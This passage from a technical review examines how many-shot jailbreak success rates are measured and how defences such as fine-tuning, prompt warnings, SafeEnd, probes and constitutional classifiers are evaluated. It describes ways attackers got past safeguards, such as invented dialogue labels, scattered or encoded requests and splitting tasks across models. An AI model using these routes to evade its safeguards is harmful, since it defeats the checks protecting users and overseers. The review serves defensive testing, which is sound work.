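A researcher can estimate h and f by having people label a sample of the answers. The method also includes the uncertainty of these estimates in the final margin of error, which can widen it considerably. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 2 of 50 hand-checked refusals, its actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

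Subtracting a baseline scored by the same judge also removes the false alarms, but it multiplies the true difference by h − f, the judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. This works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both conditions. A very long prompt that causes garbled answers could easily make those rates differ.

### How reliable the judges are

Judges tend to err in different directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose models, whose instructions were not tuned, caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful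 ones by up to 24 percentage points.

False alarms are a particular problem for attacks that generate many answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people check 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) In one comparison, the best-of-many attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

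The paper's title refers to its finding that four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance on these answers. Selection affects that finding too, because the sample contains only answers that one judge had already flagged and so leaves out most of the clear refusals that any judge would get right. The judges' accuracy on all answers would probably be higher. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

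Kim and colleagues report that their judge, GPT-4o, was 96% accurate on 500 samples of harmful questions and answers. This figure mainly measures how often it recognised harmful answers, and they don't separately report how often it mistook refusals for harmful answers. The judge's mistakes could therefore account for rates of a few percent in their results, but not plausibly for rates of 80% or more.

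### What counts as a harmful answer

Judges sometimes disagree because they define success differently. The simplest ones search for refusal phrases and count any response without one as a success, even nonsense. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that such a judge consistently reported higher success rates than judges based on language models, and agreed with them only slightly more than expected by chance.

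Bin Safi used eight models as judges to sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasive answers, harmful compliance and gibberish. The share of harmful compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge, while the share of non-refusals ranged only from 38% to 61%. The smaller judges mostly labelled harmful answers as evasive, especially when the answers were written as fiction or history. On another 900 answers, one judge found no harmful compliance but still agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time, because most answers were clear refusals.

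The written grading rules also affect the results. If someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, the answer could count as a refusal or as an evasion. Bin Safi found that treating such answers as evasions raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. A report should therefore give the full grading instructions and the number of answers in each category.

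### Fifty requests are not 250 cases

Shuffling the examples five times turns 50 requests into 250 answers, but answers to the same request tend to be alike. The usual way to account for this is to divide the number of answers by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per request and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. These are the 95% margins of error for 250 answers with a 20% success rate:

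| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent answers | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 5 points |
| 0.3 | 114 | 7 points |
| 0.8 | 60 | 10 points |
| 1 | 50 | 11 points |

Treating all the answers as independent can therefore make the margin less than half its proper size. The error doesn't push the success rate up or down, but it makes chance differences look real. When ρ is high, the remedy is to use more requests. (If the claim concerns only those 50 requests, and not harmful requests in general, the variation between shuffles is what matters.)

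Evan Miller of Anthropic (not the Miller of the hot-hand research) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from either 100 templates or 10. The standard deviation of a model's score across sets was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

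Statistical corrections cannot fully fix a test that draws on very few sources. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single software project, resampling whole projects produced intervals that never contained the correct score, because one project gives no information about how projects differ. A many-shot test has a similar weakness if every prompt uses the same set of harmful examples.

When no attack succeeds in a small sample, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works better near 0% and 100%. With no successes in 50 independent requests, both give an upper limit of about 7%.

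Comparisons become more precise if the tester uses the same requests in both conditions and analyses the difference for each request, as Miller advises. With success rates of 20% and 30% on 50 requests, the margin of error for the difference is about 17 percentage points if the tester ignores the pairing. If the results have a correlation of 0.5 across requests, pairing reduces the margin to about 12 points. That is still larger than the ten-point difference, which could therefore be due to chance.

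### A checklist for reading a reported rate

1. Find out how the researchers chose the requests. If they kept only requests that a model had refused, look for a baseline from new runs.
2. Read some of the requests, and check that answering them would actually be harmful.
3. Check how many tries each request got and whether one success was enough. Compare rates only for equal numbers of tries, and expect plain requests to have had as many as the attack.
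4. Look for the judge's exact name, its instructions and its error rates on answers from this model under this attack. A success rate close to the false alarm rate is not evidence that the attack works.
5. Look for separate counts of refusals, evasive answers, harmful answers and nonsense. If a judge almost never uses one category, someone should read a sample of its decisions.
6. Count the distinct requests and sets of examples, not the answers. If the report gives no margin of error, 100 divided by the square root of the number of independent requests is a cautious estimate in percentage points.
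7. For a claimed difference, check that both conditions used the same requests, judge and settings, and look for a margin on the difference itself.

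## Choosing a defence and checking that it works

A defence against planted patterns can act through the model's training, the prompt, the model's activations, or filters around the model. The choice depends partly on the defender's access to the model. A company that uses a model through an API can add text to prompts and run its own filters, but it can't retrain the model or see its activations. A developer that releases a model's weights can train it to resist attacks, but can't stop people who download it from undoing the training or leaving out the filters.

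A buyer choosing a defence needs to know how far it lowers the attack success rate, how it affects harmless requests, and whether it still works once attackers know about it. A low attack success rate is not enough to recommend a defence, because a model that refused every request would have a rate of zero.

### Training the model

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic measured many-shot attacks at several stages of safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training raised the intercept (the model's initial resistance) but did not lower the exponent (how fast examples wear it down). (One caption in the study has the intercept falling, but the main text has it rising.)

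They then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, the training data paired attacks of up to ten examples with harmless answers. In the reinforcement learning version, they penalised a smaller Claude 2.0 model for harmful answers to attacks of the same length. The intercept rose again, but the exponent hardly changed. K, the level at which the curve flattens out, did not change noticeably either.

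A short test can't distinguish a higher intercept from a lower exponent. In the earlier worked example, the intercept was 10 and the exponent 0.25. Suppose one defence raises the intercept to 15, while another lowers the exponent to 0.145. The probability of the harmful answer would be:

| | 48 examples | 2,900 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.2% | 26% |
| Intercept raised to 15 | 0.3% | 13% |
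| Exponent lowered to 0.145 | 0.3% | 4% |

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery report that training can flatten the curve after all. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that contained 8 to 65 planted dialogues and ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence tasks, included to preserve useful in-context learning. Half of the attacks labelled the user and assistant with invented markers instead of the model's own.

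The next table shows the share of answers to the longest attacks that were inappropriate, averaged over two AI judges. These attacks had 28 examples for the third set of requests and 48 for the others.

| Final request | Original model, real markers | Original model, invented labels | Fine-tuned model, real markers | Fine-tuned model, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, set 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
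| Harmful, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful, set 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Harmless, with insults in the examples | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

After fine-tuning, the negative log-likelihood of the inappropriate answers stopped falling as examples were added, except on the first set, where it kept falling slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would reappear on that set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the attack would fit easily. The estimate is rough, because the fitted lines cross the danger level at about 200 examples with invented labels and 550 with real markers. If the second line's slope were at the edge of its margin of error, that crossing would move past 2,000.

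Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from Anil and colleagues' 2024 result because they included attacks with invented labels. Attack length is another likely reason. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as the ones they tested, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested supervised training on attacks with up to 30. It is easier to flatten the curve within the range of lengths used in training than beyond it, and no one has yet shown that this kind of training still works against attacks several times longer than those used in training.

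The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, well within the margin of error. However, its replies had become less explanatory, and judges who compared the two models in long harmless conversations preferred the original's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18% to 23%.

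Another version of the training also taught the model to predict the invented assistant's replies. This flattened the curve very effectively, but Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned it because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

### Adding text to the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that add text to the prompt. Each prompt contained 205 harmful examples followed by a request about deception. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. Position may explain part of the gap, since one warning came right before the answer and the refusals came at the start of a very long prompt.

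The 2% figure is impressive, but the study's main text gives no results for an attacker who knows about the warnings. The researchers also left measuring the effect on ordinary work for later. A model given a jailbreak warning with every request could easily start treating harmless requests as suspect.

A newer method adds just one example. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues present SafeEnd, which puts a short request about bypassing security checks, together with a refusal, after the user's request. The added text is always the same. These are the success rates of many-shot attacks, along with the average score on seven benchmarks of general ability and long-document work:

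| Model | HarmBench, before → after | AdvBench, before → after | Average benchmark score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 74.8% → 4.5% | 33.9 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 43.5% → 3.8% | 41.3 → 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.1% → 4.3% | 60.1 → 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.2% → 4.0% | 61.2 → 60.9 |

The averages mix percentages with one score out of 10, so only the changes are meaningful. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, needless refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% for Qwen. On OKTest, a similar set, they rose from 8.0% to 8.4% for Llama and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% for Qwen. Chen and colleagues give no refusal figures for GPT-4o or Gemini. The delay was about 0.05 seconds.

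SafeEnd also did better than two methods that train models to resist attacks spread over several turns. With these methods, 28% and 25% of many-shot attacks on HarmBench still succeeded against Llama. The better of the two, MUSE, raised needless refusals on XSTest from 9% to 28%.

The example works only at the end of the prompt. When Llama was tested on HarmBench, the attack still succeeded 58.0% of the time with the example at the start and 42.5% with it in the middle. Chen and colleagues explain the defence as a corrective training step that moves the activations for the harmful request back to where the model refuses. But in models like Llama, attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. Text after the request therefore cannot change the request's activations, so the explanation can't be right as stated. Their formula also adds up the examples' effects regardless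 of order, so it doesn't predict that position matters. A simpler explanation is that recent text has more influence, as Dai and Patel found for planted examples.

With this placement, the prompt ends with a different request and a refusal, and Chen and colleagues don't explain what determines which request the model answers. The benchmark scores suggest that it usually answers the right one. But the success rates of two multi-turn attacks fell to 0.0% on all four models, in one case from 100%, and someone should read those replies to check that the models were refusing the attacker's request rather than reacting to the added example.

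It is also unclear how long the attacks were. The main results supposedly use 32 examples, but the same undefended HarmBench rates are listed elsewhere for 64 examples with Llama and 256 with Qwen. With SafeEnd, attack success stayed at or below about 4% from 32 to 256 examples. The examples were probably short, since the average prompt lengths listed for various models were only about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens.

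The biggest gap in the testing is that none of the attacks was designed to get around SafeEnd, and Chen and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. Because the added text is public and never changes, an attacker can test attacks on an exact copy of the defence. The 4% is therefore best read as the success rate of attackers who don't know that the defence exists.

Even without a defence, rates of harmful answers are hard to compare across studies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 63.5% of the time in this study, up to 45% in Ackerman and Panickssery's study, and at most 10% after the standard harmful examples in Kim and colleagues' study. A defence tested on the most effective version of the attack can show a much larger reduction, so a buyer should test competing defences on the same prompts.

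### Changing or reading the activations

A developer with access to a model's internals can push its activations in a chosen direction while it reads or writes. Ackerman and Panickssery used this method to try to strengthen the model's distinction between its own text and the user's, so that it would stop treating an invented assistant's replies as its own. They tried several directions, many layers and different strengths, but the push was either too weak to stop the attack or also disrupted normal in-context processing.

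They suspected that the model had not learned what the added signal meant, so they trained it to use the signal. It learned to perfectly identify the tokens carrying the "assistant" signal, but this did not help it refuse many-shot attacks. No version reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

Reading the activations has been more successful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations whether an exchange is harmful:

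P(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token would not block a harmless answer.

A probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, 1.4% of attacks got past a probe that used all of the model's layers. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. The researchers cut every exchange to 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the length of the longest many-shot prompts in the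 2024 study.

### Removing invented dialogue turns

Chat models use special markers to separate the user's text from the assistant's. If a user pastes those markers into a message to fake a conversation, a program can strip them out before the message reaches the model. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't stop an attacker who labels the fake turns with ordinary words instead.

Anil and colleagues tried swapping the two labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the intercept but not the exponent, and seemed to make the attack slightly more effective. As the prompt went on, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real ones.

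Ackerman and Panickssery had better results from forcing the attacker to use invented labels. This nearly eliminated harmful answers from the original Llama model, although the model still insulted users 63.5% of the time. They suspect that this small model had trouble following unfamiliar labels. If so, the filter would work less well on more capable models.

Stripping markers does not affect assistant turns that an API customer supplies in the proper format. A provider that keeps its own record of each conversation could reject replies that its model never wrote. But many customers write such turns for good reasons, such as showing the model examples of correct answers.

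### Classifying requests and answers

A filter that counts harmful examples would catch a plain many-shot attack but miss the attacks in which Kim and colleagues put essays or placeholder text before the request, because that text contains nothing harmful. Only the instruction, the final request and the answer could reveal those attacks. Lowering the filter's threshold would not help, because it would block ordinary long documents before it caught them.

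A filter that checks the model's answer avoids this problem, because its result doesn't depend on whether a planted pattern, a long prompt or something else made the model comply. However, it can't detect damage that looks harmless, such as a wrong label caused by poisoned examples.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pair cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. The system needed about 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real users' requests.

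Cunningham and colleagues later found two ways around such systems. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in a code that looks harmless when read without the question. Both methods tend to make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another, though a different attack might lower it less.

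One remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing. To save computation, later versions send only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the final version uses a probe to select them. Testers tried to break each system with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A break counted as serious only if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

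| System | Serious breaks | Attack queries | Extra computation, relative to the first system | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first, there would have been about a 12% chance of finding one break or none in 198,000 queries. The target questions and the rewards for attackers also changed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.073% rate of their own version of the older design is a fairer baseline.

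According to the study, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The study has no separate results for many-shot attacks, and classifiers trained on weapons questions would not block insults or deception.

A block rate for one known attack is even weaker evidence about new ones. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That technique had prompted the US export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. The figure shows that Anthropic fixed that problem, but a different technique could succeed much more often.

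### What system cards report

In a system card, a developer describes a model's safety tests and abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has no section on many-shot attacks, and its section on long context covers a programming benchmark. The card does cover conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm. The new model did about as well in these as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

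The card's tests of adaptive attacks are more useful, although they mostly concern hacking. In one, an AI attacker can call the model up to 400 times, see when the safeguards block it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

Outside testers also attacked it. One firm spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, but in four sessions its testers produced a working exploit by giving Fable 5.1 harmless-looking parts of the job and having a weaker model do the rest. An automated attacker from another firm, Gray Swan, got useful answers to 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

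In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. VentureBeat describes figures on these attacks from an Anthropic system card of February 2026. Against an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

A report on many-shot attacks could use the same format as these results, which are not from many-shot attacks. The report would show the success rate by number of attempts and by number of examples, with and without safeguards.

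### Keeping useful in-context learning

A model may use the same ability to learn both an invoice format and a harmful habit from its prompt, so a defence that weakens that ability could also make the model less useful. The failed attempts at steering activations are consistent with this. Fine-tuning was more promising because it stopped the model from picking up insults without any visible loss on a harmless pattern task. It may be possible to teach a model which patterns to follow without making it worse at detecting them.

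The harmless task was a good choice because the model had to work out the rule from up to 64 examples, without instructions. Each example paired 16 ones and zeros with 16 labels, "even" or "odd". But it was only one task, and the training had included other sequence problems. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning and reading, so they don't show whether SafeEnd makes a model worse at learning new rules.

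A tester can measure the loss by comparing how much the examples help with and without the defence:

retained learning = (Aₙ − A₀ with the defence) / (Aₙ − A₀ without it)

Aₙ is the accuracy with n examples and A₀ is the accuracy with none. Suppose examples raise accuracy from 50% to 90% without the defence, but only from 60% to 80% with it. The defence lowers Aₙ by only 10 points, but it halves the gain from examples, Aₙ − A₀, from 40 points to 20.

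The tasks should use rules invented for the test, so that the model can't rely on what it learned in training. Some should have the same dialogue format as an attack. Others should contain offensive text for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a model to label abusive messages for a moderation team. A defence that treats any series of offensive examples as an attack would fail these tasks.

### An acceptance procedure

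1. Before testing, write down what the attacker controls, how long the prompt can be, how many attempts to allow, and what rates of harmful answers and needless refusals are acceptable. Choose a sample size to match. Zero successes in 300 independent requests rule out a rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence.
2. Measure the intercept and exponent with and without the defence, using the same requests and several separate sets of examples. Report sampled success rates too. An external filter doesn't change the model's own curve, so for a filter, measure how often harmful answers reach the user at each prompt length.
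3. Test well beyond the trained length. If training used up to 50 examples, try 100, 200, 400 and so on, up to about 90% of the context window. Fit the curve to the shorter prompts and check whether it predicts the longer ones.
4. Replace the harmful examples with harmless ones, and then with ordinary prose of the same length, under a neutral instruction. If harmful answers remain common, the defence may be detecting the examples without fixing the model's weakness in long prompts.
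5. Measure retained learning, needless refusals, ordinary benchmark scores and delay, on both short and long prompts. Have people compare some of the answers, because a change in style may not affect the scores.
6. Tell skilled attackers exactly how the defence works, show them when it blocks them, and let them revise their attacks within a fixed budget. They should be free to change the dialogue labels and to combine the many-shot attack with others. Run the best attacks on new requests, and give the success rate for one attempt and for many.
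7. If the system has several defences, test them together. Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks would miss only 0.25% if their mistakes were independent, but up to 5% if they miss the same attacks.
8. Repeat the adaptive test whenever the model, the prompt format or a filter changes. Old attacks are useful for catching a defence that has stopped working, but a defence can block all of them and still fail against a new one.
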